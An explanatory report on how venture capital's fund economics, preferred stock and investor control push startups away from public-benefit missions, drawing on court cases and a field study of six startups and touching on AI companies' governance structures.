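# Why venture-backed startups drift from public-benefit missions, and how AI companies can be governed instead

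## What is a venture-backed startup, and what does it mean for one to drift from its mission?

A venture-backed startup is a young company that pays for its growth by selling shares to venture capital funds. Each fund is a pool of money with a fixed life, usually about ten years, that buys stakes in new companies to sell them later at a profit. The fund turns its shares into cash through an exit, which is either a sale of the company or an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Some of these companies also have a public purpose, such as better food for infants or safer artificial intelligence. Mission drift is a lasting shift away from that public purpose in how a company acts, what it says it is for, or who controls it. The problem is old in company law and management research. It now comes up in debates about AI because OpenAI, which makes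 ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both announced a public purpose and then raised billions of dollars from investors.

Aguirre (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital*, a field study of six firms, puts the share of startups that get venture capital below one percent and cites startup failure rates of 75 to 90 percent. Banks avoid lending to companies that are so likely to fail, and money from founders' savings and wealthy individuals is seldom enough, so a company that must spend millions before it earns anything has few alternatives to venture capital.

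### From founding to exit

Suppose two engineers start a company, Lantern, to make software that reads chest X-rays for rural clinics with no radiologist. They keep 80 percent of the ordinary shares and set aside 20 percent for staff. They elect the whole board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, so for now the founders control the company.

A venture fund then pays $5 million for new shares equal to 20 percent of the enlarged company. It receives preferred stock, which typically carries rights that ordinary shares lack: first claim on the money in a sale, a say in who sits on the board, and vetoes over certain large decisions. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the board seat as a way for investors to reduce their risk. Lantern spends the $5 million and raises two larger rounds on the same terms.

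| Stage | Money raised | Founders | Staff | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | none | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| First round | $5 million | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Second round | $20 million | 51% | 13% | 36% |
| Third round | $75 million | 41% | 10% | 49% |

The founders sold a fifth of the company three times and lost their majority without ever deciding to give it up.

The first claim on sale money matters most when a company sells for a moderate price. If a buyer pays $120 million for Lantern, the investors can take back their $100 million first, leaving $20 million for founders and staff to share. If a buyer pays $1 billion, the investors do better by converting their preferred stock into ordinary shares and taking 49 percent. Investors and founders can therefore judge the same offer quite differently.

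Outcomes can be worse than the table shows. When a company misses its targets and has to sell shares at a lower price than before (a "down round"), Fan and Nguyen note that the new investors may insist on converting the earlier investors' preferred stock to ordinary shares, or on a new board that they control. They also cite court cases in which venture firms owned most of a company. One firm held more than 65 percent of a company called ACT, and in another case Sequoia ended up with 60 percent of the startup NetScaler while the founder was left with 3 percent.

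The fund on Lantern's board invests other people's money. General partners run the fund. They pick the companies, take the board seats and decide whether to press for an exit. Limited partners, mostly pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and rich families, supply the money. Aguirre puts a typical contribution at $5 million to $50 million. General partners earn a yearly fee and a share of the profits, and they have to turn the fund's holdings into cash before its term ends. Even a general partner who admires Lantern's work in rural clinics may therefore have to account to a pension fund for the return.

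Venture-backed startups can exit through a sale or an IPO, but the two are not equally common or interchangeable. Lemley and McCreary (2021) argue that the venture model favours sale to an established company, partly because a sale is quicker and avoids the cost of listing. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) point out in *No Exit* that when the Biden administration's antitrust enforcers challenged more startup acquisitions, the number of IPOs did not rise to make up for it. There were very large exits of both kinds in 2026. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, for $60 billion, the largest acquisition of a venture-backed startup so far, according to The Information. Anthropic went public in November, and its staff gained a total of $430 billion overnight, Fortune reported.

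Either way the investor gets one large payment. The blogger benn remarks in *Startups (still) aren't businesses (yet?)* that no venture capitalist hopes to divide up a steady profit every quarter. The worry is therefore that a company will drift toward whatever raises its price at exit. This is slightly different from drifting toward profit, because a company can be under that pressure for years while losing money.

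### What directors owe, and to whom

Most American venture-backed companies are Delaware corporations, whose directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders. Directors must inform themselves properly before deciding (the duty of care) and put the company's interests above their own (the duty of loyalty). A director nominated by a venture fund owes these duties to all the stockholders, even though they usually work for the fund too.

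Accounts differ on whether this obliges Lantern's board to maximise profit. Goodword's *Four Decisions That Keep Founders From Losing Their Companies*, a company blog post reporting the views of the entrepreneur Eric Ries, warns founders that, under current law, the standard charter line permitting "any lawful act or activity" amounts to an instruction to maximise shareholder value. *Harvard Law Review*'s chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, by contrast, says that directors can largely take other people's interests into account, even in an ordinary corporation. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

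The milder reading seems closer to how courts behave. Lantern's board can charge rural clinics half price and defend the discount as a way to build a reputation, and a judge will very probably accept that reason. The board runs into difficulty if it openly gives away stockholders' money to benefit someone else, or if it sells control of the company, because Delaware courts review such sales more closely.

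But deference protects a board that abandons the clinics as much as one that serves them. Stockholders can vote for directors and sue them, but the clinics can do neither. The law therefore allows a company to pursue a mission without giving anyone outside the company the means to enforce it. Boards also often mistakenly think they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, according to the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose work is the starting point for the *Harvard Law Review* chapter. A board that believes this will act as if the duty were real.

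### Separating votes from money

A share normally carries both a claim on the company's money (economic rights) and a vote on who runs it (control rights), but lawyers can separate the two. If each of the Lantern founders' shares carried ten votes and every other share carried one, the founders would have about 87 percent of the votes with only 41 percent of the economic rights. Mark Zuckerberg had this kind of arrangement when Facebook went public. Fortune's *To build a billion-dollar company, keep your founder in the CEO spot* (2015) reported that he held just over a quarter of the shares and almost 60 percent of the voting power.

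Venture investors routinely use the same separation. Aguirre observes that they typically negotiate for board seats and vetoes out of proportion to the stock they own. OpenAI and Anthropic gave control to parties that are neither founders nor investors. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* describes these parties, a nonprofit parent at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic, as third parties committed to AI safety and ethics. Weiss (2026) doubts that this arrangement has much effect, because such outsiders often lack the leverage or expertise to resist entrepreneurs and investors.

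Keeping control also seems to cost founders money. *The throne vs. the kingdom*, which used data from more than 6,000 private companies, found that each additional level of founder control (keeping the chief executive's post, or a majority of the board) was associated with a valuation 17 to 22 percent lower. Low valuations may partly explain why founders keep control, since a founder whose company attracts few bidders faces less pressure to give anything up. And a founder who keeps control protects only their own wishes, which may change.

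### How to tell drift from other changes

It is easy to accuse a company of drift, so it helps to have signs that an outsider can check. The three signs are the company's legal purpose, what it does when the mission costs money, and who can overrule its management.

The legal purpose is the easiest to verify, because it is written in a charter with dated amendments. If Lantern's charter commits it to rural clinics and a later version leaves them out, the change is strong evidence of drift. But checking the charter misses many cases, because a company whose charter allowed any lawful activity from the start can abandon its mission without amending the charter.

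To judge whether a company has drifted, one can look at what it does when its mission and its revenue conflict, such as whether it turns down money or takes money it would once have refused. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from an investment firm, notes that a coordinated slowdown would also have held Anthropic's competitors in place behind it. So the call may have been sincere, but it doesn't show what Anthropic does when its mission and its revenue conflict. Aguirre's example of Plum Organics, a baby food company, is more informative. As a startup, Plum gave away one package of food for every premium one it sold. Some years after Campbell Soup bought it for $250 million in 2013, Plum quietly let its certification as a socially responsible business lapse.

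Founders also tend to lose control of their companies. *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms that Go Public?* (Broughman and Fried, 2020) examined 18,000 startups and found that 60 percent of founders were no longer chief executive by the time of an IPO. Only half of the rest kept the job for another three years, which leaves about one founder in five. Measured from the first venture round, before anyone knows which companies will go public, a founder's chance of holding real control of a public company for three years was 0.4 percent. This is good evidence about control but not about missions, because a replacement may care as much about the clinics as the founders did. Still, a founder's character is weak protection for a promise if the founder will probably be replaced.

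Some changes that look like drift are sensible changes of plan. Lantern might learn that its clinics can already get X-rays read and badly need help with ultrasound instead. One test is whether someone who cared only about the founding purpose, and knew what the company knew, would have made the same choice. Detours are harder to judge. If Lantern starts selling to rich city hospitals "for now" to pay for the rural work, the decision may be wise, or it may lead the company to abandon the rural work. The only way to find out is to record what the company promised and check later whether it kept that promise.

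Other companies never had a mission to drift from. Management scholars call it greenwashing when firms mislead the public about their environmental record, and the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, whom Aguirre cites, suspect that many managers who profess wider aims are serving themselves. If a company never gave up anything for its stated purpose, its later pursuit of profit is not drift, so a charge of drift needs some record of such a sacrifice.

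### The "default container" argument

This report examines the claim that founders with a public purpose choose the venture-backed startup structure by default, because it is the one their lawyers and funders know, and that the terms of this structure then determine what the company pursues.

The Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, called the venture-funded startup the "default container" for developing transformative technology. It said the model works well for fast-growing companies with few physical assets, but thought it dangerous for infrastructure on which a society depends, and as the default way to distribute the returns from AI. In October 2024 the project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, applied the phrase "default container" to AI companies. It said that "organizations tend to do what organizations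 are designed to do", and that profit incentives will often force startups away from their original public-benefit missions.

Ries gives the most detailed account of how the default takes hold. He wrote *The Lean Startup*, a widely used manual for founders, and in *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech* (2026) he concedes that he taught people how to build something worth protecting but not how to protect it. In *How to build a company that withstands any era* (Rachitsky, 2026), he describes a founder who asks for legal protections for the mission when incorporating. The lawyer advises waiting for some success first. The first investors say there is no need yet, and later investors worry that unusual terms will put off the next ones. When the company is preparing for its IPO, the finance chief says it is too late. Nobody in the story opposes the mission, and Ries told Thought Economics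 that most investors are amoral about such things. He is selling a book and his evidence here is anecdotal, but the sequence fits the Lantern table, in which the founders' bargaining power shrinks with every round.

In its strongest form, the argument doesn't assume that anyone acts in bad faith. Founders accept standard investment terms when their bargaining position is weakest. Those terms give votes and vetoes to investors who need an exit. Managers learn which results bring in the next funding round, and the company hires and plans accordingly. Leaders who resist lose their posts, or their companies run out of cash, so the companies that survive ten years are disproportionately those whose leaders didn't resist. If this is right, the founders' sincerity should make little difference, and drift should occur even where the investors share the mission.

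The argument could be wrong in at least two ways. Founders who already lean toward profit may be the ones who seek venture money, in which case their earlier preference, rather than the venture-backed form, would explain the drift. Or the drift may come from needing a lot of capital, whatever the organisation's legal form. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* adds that charitably minded founders often default to nonprofits instead, and that no organisation's incentives perfectly match an altruistic mission. Charities, for example, have to please donors. So the argument holds only if venture-backed companies drifted more than comparable organisations that raised similar sums on other terms.

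## Why does venture capital need fast growth and an exit?

The general partners of a venture fund promise their limited partners a large cash profit within a fixed time, whether the fund invests in software for rural clinics or in an online casino. If the venture-backed form pushes companies in a particular direction, the push begins with this promise.

### How the partners earn their money

General partners usually work for "2 and 20". Aguirre explains that they charge a yearly fee of about 2 percent of the fund's money, however the investments turn out, and keep about 20 percent of any profit. On a $200 million fund, the fee is $4 million a year, or $40 million over ten years. If the partners turn the $200 million into $700 million, they also divide $100 million of the profit among themselves. If they only return the $200 million, or lose half of it, they get no profit share. Broughman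 and Wansley (2023) point out in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, a law review article, that the partners therefore share in gains but not in losses, which gives them a reason to favour risk.

The fund's ten-year deadline matters to limited partners because a leftover stake in a private company is hard to sell. Aguirre reports that funds commonly extend the deadline by a year or two, and that some estimates put the average life of a fund at twelve to fourteen years. Even so, a fund near its end may press for a sale that suits its portfolio when the company would be worth more if sold later.

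Delay also lowers the internal rate of return, which partners depend on to raise their next fund. This is the yearly growth rate that would turn the money invested into the money received, given the dates of each. An investment that returns ten times the money after one year has a rate of 900 percent. If the same payment arrives after ten years, the rate is about 26 percent. A smaller gain can even have a higher rate than a larger one. Tripling the money in three years is a return of 44 percent a year, while multiplying it by six in eight years is only 25 percent.

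### Why one company has to pay for the rest

Venture investors lose money on many of their companies and earn most of their returns from very few. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) gives the commonly cited figures, which come from Horsley Bridge, a firm that had invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6 percent of the investments produced about 60 percent of the returns. The best funds also lost money on individual companies more often than the good ones did. Dixon wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm, and the data are old and come from funds that one investor had picked, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

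Suppose a fund raises $200 million from limited partners who want three times their money, or $600 million. Tripling money in ten years takes a return of about 12 percent a year, which is roughly what Aguirre says a fund must earn to count as a success. The fund's companies have to bring in more than $600 million, because the general partners take a fifth of the profit. Leaving fees aside, $700 million is enough: the profit is $500 million, the general partners keep $100 million of it, and the limited partners get their $600 million. (If fees use up $40 million, the partners must earn the same $700 million from only $160 million of investments, which is more than four times the money.)

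If the best company supplies 60 percent of those proceeds, it must bring in $420 million. By then, the fund will probably own a smaller share of the company than it first bought. A fund that took 20 percent of Lantern, the X-ray company, in the first round would hold about 13 percent after the third, and about 10 percent after a similar fourth round. For a 10 percent stake to bring in $420 million, the company has to sell for $4.2 billion.

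If Lantern became a steadily profitable business worth $100 million and served every rural clinic that needed it, the fund's share would be worth $10 million. The fund would need 70 such companies to meet its target. Lantern's first investors valued it at $25 million, so its value would have to grow by about two-thirds every year to reach $4.2 billion in ten years.

Dixon's figures pool many funds, and a single fund's returns could be spread more evenly. But Aguirre reaches much the same result with an example fund that puts $10 million into each of ten startups and owns 20 percent of each at exit. If all ten sell for $100 million, the fund doubles its money, which over ten years is about 7 percent a year, no better than a stock market index. If five fail completely, three sell for $150 million, one for $250 million and one for $1 billion, the fund more than triples its money, so a partner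 would prefer this portfolio despite its five failures. The billion-dollar company supplies 59 percent of the total.

Most funds probably miss the target. Aguirre repeats an estimate that about 95 percent of funds return less than three times the money invested, a figure that goes back to a 2017 TechCrunch article. If that is even roughly right, a company's investors are usually behind and looking for a larger win than they originally planned for.

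### Who gets what in a sale

Preferred stock splits a company's sale price unevenly to protect investors. Suppose investors pay $50 million for 40 percent of a company with no other assets. If everyone held ordinary shares, the founders could sell the company the next day for the $50 million in its bank account and keep $30 million. The investors' first claim on sale money, called a liquidation preference, prevents this. If their preferred stock is convertible, as at Lantern, they can give up that claim and take their 40 percent of the price instead.

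| Sale price | Investors receive | Founders and staff receive |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | nothing |
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $125 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | $80 million | $120 million |
| $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million |

The investors receive $50 million at any sale price from $50 million to $125 million, so they lose nothing if a gamble lowers the price within that range. If a buyer offers $100 million, the board could accept, or it could refuse and rush out a new product, with an even chance that the company ends up worth $50 million or $140 million. The gamble is bad for the company as a whole, since its average result is $95 million. But the investors would get either $50 million or $56 million, an average of $3 million more than the offer gives them. Founders and staff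 would get either nothing or $84 million, an average of $8 million less than the offer gives them.

Founders in this position should be more cautious than investors, because they bear the full loss if the sale price falls from $125 million to $50 million but keep only 60 cents of each dollar above $125 million. Broughman and Wansley concede that convertible preferred stock can discourage founders from taking risks near the price at which investors would convert. Below $50 million, the incentives reverse. Founders get nothing from a sale, so they have nothing to lose by gambling, while investors bear every further loss and may want to sell at once.

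Some investors negotiate for participating preferred stock, which pays back their investment and then gives them a share of what remains. In the $100 million sale, they would get $70 million instead of $50 million.

### Control between funding rounds

Investors also have several ways to influence a company long before anyone offers to buy it. They rarely provide all the money a business plan requires up front. Broughman and Wansley describe a usual "runway" of 12 to 24 months, after which the company must raise another round, and investors and founders agree in advance on the milestones it should reach by then. Existing investors can decline to put in more, which deprives the company of their money and makes outsiders ask why the people who know it best have stopped investing.

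This staging limits what investors lose on a bad idea. It also means that a company still losing money must grow to survive. A startup that can live on its own revenue escapes most of this pressure, leaving its investors with only their contractual rights. Broughman and Wansley infer that investors have some reason to encourage expansion before a company earns anything on each sale. Investors can also push for faster growth by setting ambitious milestones. The chief executive of Zenefits, an insurance startup that Broughman and Wansley discuss, planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014. A board member from Andreessen Horowitz said the number should be five times higher. The company knowingly let staff sell insurance without licences until regulators in Washington state began an investigation.

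Venture capital contracts give investors vetoes. At Trados, a translation software company, the first venture investor could block changes to the charter, new shares, dividends, share buybacks, changes to the board's size and any change of control. The dividend veto matters for a company with a mission because it lets an investor stop the company from becoming a business that pays its owners a modest income.

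Other clauses can also lead to a sale. A drag-along clause requires the remaining shareholders to go along with a sale once a specified group has approved it. Preferred stock may also carry a right of redemption, which lets its holders make the company buy them out after a fixed time, as the law firm Morris James explains. A company that has spent its cash on growth may be able to pay them only by finding a buyer.

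### The Trados sale

The history of Trados is unusually well documented because a former employee sued its directors. Laster (2013), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, set it out in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* after a five-day trial.

Trados was sixteen years old and had a successful product when it took venture money in 2000 to prepare for an IPO. Its revenue grew every year and reached $24.8 million in 2003. At the end of that year Sameer Gandhi, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia who sat on the board, told his colleagues that Trados might well become an attractive software company, but that Sequoia owned too little of it to hope for more than part of its money back. In 2004 the board dismissed the chief executive and began looking for a buyer. The new chief executive produced a record quarterly profit of $1.1 million and asked for $4 million to expand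 into a neighbouring market. The investors on the board showed little interest, according to Broughman and Wansley, and Gandhi told Sequoia that he was not spending much time on the company.

By then the investors could claim $57.9 million ahead of everyone else. Their stock earned an 8 percent annual dividend, and unpaid dividends were added to that claim, so the company had to grow just to keep the ordinary shares from losing value. The best likely price for the company was about $60 million, so managers with ordinary shares had almost no reason to help sell it. The board therefore adopted a plan that paid managers for completing a sale.

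SDL, another translation company, bought Trados for $60 million in July 2005. Three executives received the first $7.8 million under the management plan, and the investors received the other $52.2 million. The common stockholders got nothing. Without the plan, they would have received $2.1 million. The board approved the sale without a special committee or an outside opinion that the price was fair, as Financier Worldwide's *Delaware Court of Chancery discusses 'exit rights' in venture-backed companies* notes. One of the three executives was a founder whose votes the deal needed. When he seemed to hesitate, his share of the plan rose from 12 to 14 percent.

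Laster found that the process was unfair and that the investors' directors had a conflict of interest, partly because their time was worth more to them at other companies. The directors still won, because the ordinary shareholders had lost nothing by the sale. A defence expert had valued the whole company at $51.9 million, according to *In re Trados S'holder Litig*, the law firm Potter Anderson's summary of the case. This was less than the investors' preference, so the ordinary shares were already worth nothing before the sale. Trados could probably have survived on its own, but Laster saw no realistic chance that it would "escape the gravitational pull of the large liquidation preference".

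The Trados case shows that a growing company can still disappoint a fund, and that the directors who represent the fund may then stop wanting to run the company. However, Trados had no public mission to lose, and some of its troubles were real, since it had missed budgets and failed to merge two engineering teams.

The same investors may refuse to sell when an outlier still seems possible. Broughman and Wansley describe Good Technology, a mobile security company whose board turned down an offer of $825 million in March 2015 because it hoped for an IPO at $1 billion or more. The IPO never happened. The company was running out of cash, and that September it sold to BlackBerry for $425 million. Ordinary stockholders received $40 million of that. They sued and settled for $52 million before trial.

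### Monitors or risk-seekers?

The older scholarly view is more favourable to investors. Broughman and Wansley trace it to William Sahlman's work in 1990 and later work by Paul Gompers, Josh Lerner and Ronald Gilson. In this view, investors' main problem is that founders know more about the company than they do and might waste the money or run the business for their own comfort. Staged funding lets investors stop paying a founder who misses targets. Preferred stock deters founders who privately doubt their plans, because it makes them bear more of the cost of failure. A board seat lets investors watch the accounts and, if necessary, replace the chief executive. By this reasoning, the rights that cost Trados's ordinary stockholders their money are a form of supervision, which benefits everyone who owns part of the company.

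Broughman and Wansley think this explanation was always incomplete and fits less well than it used to. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of startup boards that investors controlled after the first large round fell from 37 to 10 percent. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40 percent of founders lost the chief executive's job within 40 months. Among companies first funded between 2004 and 2014, about 15 percent had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years. Founders still often lose control later, as the figures on companies that go public showed. But investors who cared mainly about supervision would be unlikely to give up so much power over boards and chief executives.

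Their alternative starts from the difference between a fund and a founder. A fund owns parts of many companies and can profit even if most of them fail, while a founder has one company, which often makes up nearly all of their wealth. Founders may therefore prefer a good chance of a comfortable result to a small chance of an enormous one, so investors have to persuade them to take the bigger risk.

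In one example, a startup raises $20 million and its founder chooses between two strategies. The cautious strategy has equal chances of making the company worth $12 million, $20 million, $25 million or $75 million, for an average of $33 million. The bold strategy leaves it worthless half the time and otherwise worth $50 million or $150 million, for an average of $50 million. The founder values each extra dollar less than the one before, and so chooses caution if the investors hold ordinary shares. If they hold participating preferred stock, the first $20 million of any sale goes to them. The founder then gets nothing in the two worst cautious outcomes and very little in the third, and so chooses the bold strategy.

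Preferred stock can make caution unattractive, but it also makes the founder's position riskier. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors compensate founders for this risk with favours that aren't written into any contract. Investors let founders sell some shares early, leave them in their jobs when the company struggles, and help them find a dignified way out if it fails. In the example, letting the founder sell $2 million of shares when the company is doing well leaves the average payout unchanged but raises the value of the deal to the founder from $14.7 million to $17.2 million, because it reduces risk.

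Some of the harm from the gamble falls on people who had no say in it. Staff often own ordinary shares and have fewer chances to sell early. The company's shortcuts may harm customers and the public, sometimes after the investors have sold their shares or when the company can no longer pay for the damage. WeWork, the office rental company, had to abandon its IPO in 2019. By then, its founder had taken out at least $700 million through share sales and loans. Benchmark, one of its venture investors, made hundreds of millions of dollars.

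The evidence for this bargain is indirect. Investors give their advice in private, so Broughman and Wansley rely on public statements, lawsuits and well-known scandals, and scandals are a poor guide to what is typical. They chose the numbers in their example and say that other numbers could give different results. Competition between funds could also explain much of the generosity toward founders, as Broughman and Wansley partly accept.

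Still, their account fits the fund's arithmetic better than the older one, and it changes what a founder with a mission should worry about. A founder who kept control of the board would be fairly safe if investors mainly supervised founders. But if investors mainly reward founders for taking risks, a founder can keep the job, the votes and the investors' goodwill and still steer the company toward the $4.2 billion sale. Accepting ambitious targets for the next round, with a chance to sell some shares if they met them, might be enough to make Lantern's founders put off the rural clinics, even if they never lost a vote.

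### What the structure pays for

The case for venture capital is that it funds inventions that banks won't. A lender who is repaid in full earns only interest, so a few great successes can't make up for many failures. If half of a bank's startup borrowers failed and repaid nothing, it would have to charge the other half 100 percent interest just to get its money back. A shareholder's gains have no such limit, so one company that returns seventy times the money invested can make up for dozens that return nothing.

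Broughman and Wansley cite a finding that venture-backed companies, though rare, made up 47 percent of IPOs between 1995 and 2018. A count of IPOs favours companies whose investors need an exit. Amazon, Apple and Google also started with venture capital. Some of these companies might have found other money, but it is hard to see who else would have paid for years of losses on products that nobody had yet tried to sell. Liquidation preferences and staged rounds help make investors willing to fund those losses.

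This defence works best for a mission that depends on an expensive invention with a large market, because the fund and the public both gain if the company grows enormously. It is much weaker for a company whose useful size is $100 million. The venture investor Josh Kopelman has said of this mismatch, "I sell jet fuel, and some people don't want to build a jet." The founder of a smaller company would do better with funding that doesn't require an exit, if anyone will provide it while the company is still losing money.

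## What evidence is there that venture funding crowds out social goals?

A fund needs growth and an exit, so its partners have a reason to push companies toward both. The most detailed evidence on whether founders with a public purpose then give up that purpose comes from Aguirre's field study of six American startups.

Between 2017 and late 2024, Aguirre carried out about 150 interviews with staff from interns to chief executives, investors, and people at companies that buy startups. She also read investor presentations, staff handbooks and Slack channels. Most of the interviews come from one company, which she calls Pantry Mate. She began observing it in December 2019, when it was just over a year old. She spent a month at a desk in its office, shadowing the chief executive and sitting in on job interviews, and then followed its meetings remotely until January 2025.

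Aguirre reports that in all six companies, attention moved toward growth and exit after the venture money arrived, at the expense of social goals. All six had stated social goals when they were founded and had sold shares to outside investors. Otherwise Aguirre looked for variety, choosing companies in food, computing, cryptocurrency and other fields, two of which had recently been bought. One was a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance stockholders' money against a stated public benefit and the people the company affects. She picked Buffer because it had been unusually good at keeping its social goals, and Pantry Mate without knowing how it would turn out, which guards against choosing only failures.

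### Buffer

Buffer, which sells tools for managing social media accounts, set out to treat its staff well and to be far more open about its affairs than other technology companies. It raised $3.5 million in a single venture round, on favorable terms that few founders get. The round valued the company at $60 million, so Buffer sold only about 6 percent of its shares, and the investors got no board seat. The founder, Joel Gascoigne, looked for a lead investor who professed social aims.

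Buffer then became very profitable, but Gascoigne chose to grow slowly, and the lead investor began to lose interest. Gascoigne recalls suggestions that the company drop some of the practices he valued to grow faster, which he refused. A co-founder who disagreed with him about growth left. In 2018 Gascoigne spent $3.3 million, about half the company's cash, to buy out most of the investors under a clause in the original contract. Those who sold made 40.5 percent in three and a half years, or about 10 percent a year. That would be a very good return for a bank, but a 6 percent stake in a steady company worth $80 million is worth less than $5 million, which adds very little to a venture fund's returns.

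The Buffer case could also be read as one where good contract terms worked, though Aguirre takes it as proof that they can't protect a social mission. Gascoigne was able to refuse faster growth because he had kept control, and the buyout clause gave him a way to end the argument. Lantern's founders, who held 41 percent of the shares after three rounds, would have found this much harder. Buffer does show that even a founder who has given up almost nothing can come under pressure to grow faster. But the evidence for this comes mostly from Gascoigne's own blog post, so the investors' side is missing.

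### Pantry Mate and the fresh-food company

Pantry Mate makes software for commercial kitchens. Its founders wanted to reduce food waste, make kitchen work less stressful, and give their own staff decent working lives. While the company was very small, they hired a head of sustainability and won a state grant to track their customers' food waste. They then raised more than $14 million from an ordinary venture fund and an impact investor (a fund that seeks social results as well as profit).

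Much of the social work stopped over the next two years. The grant ended and nothing replaced it. The company tried a four-day week and gave it up after three months, although staff said they felt better and the chief executive saw no problem with productivity. It removed the head of sustainability from the executive team and later laid her off, along with a fifth of the workforce. The impact investor was unhappy and agreed to the layoff only if the founders produced a plan to make up for the loss. By October 2024 the investor was saying Pantry Mate might no longer belong in its portfolio.

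Resistance to the four-day week came from people inside the company who worried about investors' returns. One senior manager said that anyone who wanted "the slow grow, low risk route" should work somewhere else. Another employee felt panic when the money arrived, because it would run out quickly and everyone would now be watching. Both investors had supported the trial, and neither had asked for it to end.

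Aguirre proposes a mechanism by which social goals can suffer even when investors don't oppose them. A startup has few people and little spare money, and everyone in it knows that the next funding round depends on growth. So they put growth first and tell themselves that they will get back to the social goals when they can afford to. The founders may be sincere throughout, and may never make a decision that looks like abandoning the mission. That makes the problem hard to prevent by contract, since a veto is only useful against a decision that somebody proposes.

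Sometimes founders and investors also conflict openly. The founder of the cryptocurrency company, who wanted a more democratic internet, chose investors interested only in money because he thought they would supply the financial skill he lacked. He and the investors deadlocked almost immediately.

The most serious case is a fresh-food company that Aguirre calls Fresh Harvest. It planned to sell fruit and vegetables in rich areas and use the proceeds to serve poor ones. It raised more than $100 million over several rounds, some of it from socially minded investors. Its founder then dropped the poor areas and told staff to judge every decision on financial grounds alone. An employee setting up a project with a local government for children in low-income areas had to abandon it. This was a greater loss than the four-day week at the kitchen software company, because serving poor areas was half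 of the idea Fresh Harvest was founded on. The evidence is also thinner here, since Aguirre relies on an interview with one employee and on funding records. Staff had also come to doubt the founder's sincerity, and if they were right, venture capital may not have changed his priorities much.

### What impact investors assume

Impact investors are supposed to solve this problem by choosing companies whose business does good and helping them grow. Aguirre objects that social results don't grow in step with revenue. Pantry Mate's impact investor assumed that a company selling ten units has a tenth of the impact of one selling a hundred. That is roughly true if every sale does about the same amount of good. If Lantern sold only to rural clinics, for example, twice as many clinics would mean roughly twice as many patients helped. But the assumption fails once a company can choose between customers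 or products. Fresh Harvest's investors expected more vegetables to mean more impact, but the growth came from neighbourhoods that already had plenty of vegetables. Pantry Mate's programmers had to choose between features that a large client wanted and features that would reduce food waste, so its sales could rise without much effect on waste.

Her other objection is that purpose and profit come into conflict early. One of Pantry Mate's investors could not remember ever seeing the two in conflict in a boardroom. The impact investor had no examples either and expected such conflicts only in much larger companies, but described being "very unsettled" by the layoff of the head of sustainability. Some trade-offs seem to come from growth itself, regardless of who funds it. Buffer used to let all employees read each other's email, but stopped because this became unmanageable as the company grew.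 It explained the change in 2020, two years after most of its investors had left.

Pantry Mate's impact investor did have money at stake. If the fund missed its social targets, its partners would have to give part of their profit share to charities working on the same problems. But the fund had not set the targets in advance and did not plan to measure the results until near the end of its life, so the threat did little to influence the partners in the meantime. Aguirre would have funds set and check their social measures throughout. She would also tie some of startup executives' pay to social results, add directors responsible for the social goals to startup boards, and give impact investors a legal duty to weigh those goals alongside financial returns. Her proposals for fund terms go further, but they are also meant to make neglecting the mission cost somebody money before the fund closes.

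Wider evidence on impact funds supports part of this. Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues (2021), in *Contracts with (Social) benefits*, found that few impact funds tie pay directly to impact and most keep the usual financial incentives. However, the funds write impact into their contracts in other ways and adjust their governance to suit. Funds with higher profit goals had tighter terms on both profit and impact, the opposite of what one would expect if the social language were only for show.

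Impact funds also seem to earn less. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) calculated that their internal rates of return were 4.7 percentage points below those of traditional venture funds, and estimated that investors knowingly accept 2.5 to 3.7 points less. But Aguirre assumes that an impact fund must generally reach the same target as any other, about 12 percent a year. If its investors would accept 8.3 to 9.5 percent, a $200 million fund would have to grow to roughly $445 million to $495 million over ten years, instead of $620 million. The partners would still need some large exits, but they could be more patient with a company like Buffer.

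These investors may not be giving anything up. According to Mammoth Times' *Impact funds offer a lower-risk proposition for private-market investors* (2025), research by Kelly Posenau of Cornell and co-authors found that impact funds do about as well as other private funds after adjusting for risk. If so, the lower return may simply reflect the lower risk.

### Venture capital or lack of money?

The obvious rival explanation is that these companies were short of money. A family business or a charity that lost its funding in 2023 would probably have laid people off too, and a head of sustainability is an easy post to cut. One of Pantry Mate's investors told Aguirre that the fundraising market had dried up, so the investors told the company to cut costs. The investors didn't choose who would be laid off. At one of the two companies that were bought, an employee of the buyer said the startup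 had been "bleeding money terribly" and would have closed without the sale.

Founders and investors often told Aguirre that a company that goes out of business has no impact at all. She thinks this argument can excuse almost anything, since a startup is nearly always in some danger of going out of business. She also argues, reasonably, that venture capital creates some of the shortage of money. A company that has just raised a round hires people and spends faster, so it soon needs another. A company that grew more slowly might have had less money but been less desperate for more.

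Buffer is her best evidence against the scarcity explanation, because it was making good profits when its lead investor lost interest. But Buffer kept most of its social goals, which could be because it had cash to spare or because it got rid of its investors. The sample has no startup that stayed poor without venture money, and none that became rich and kept its venture investors happy, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

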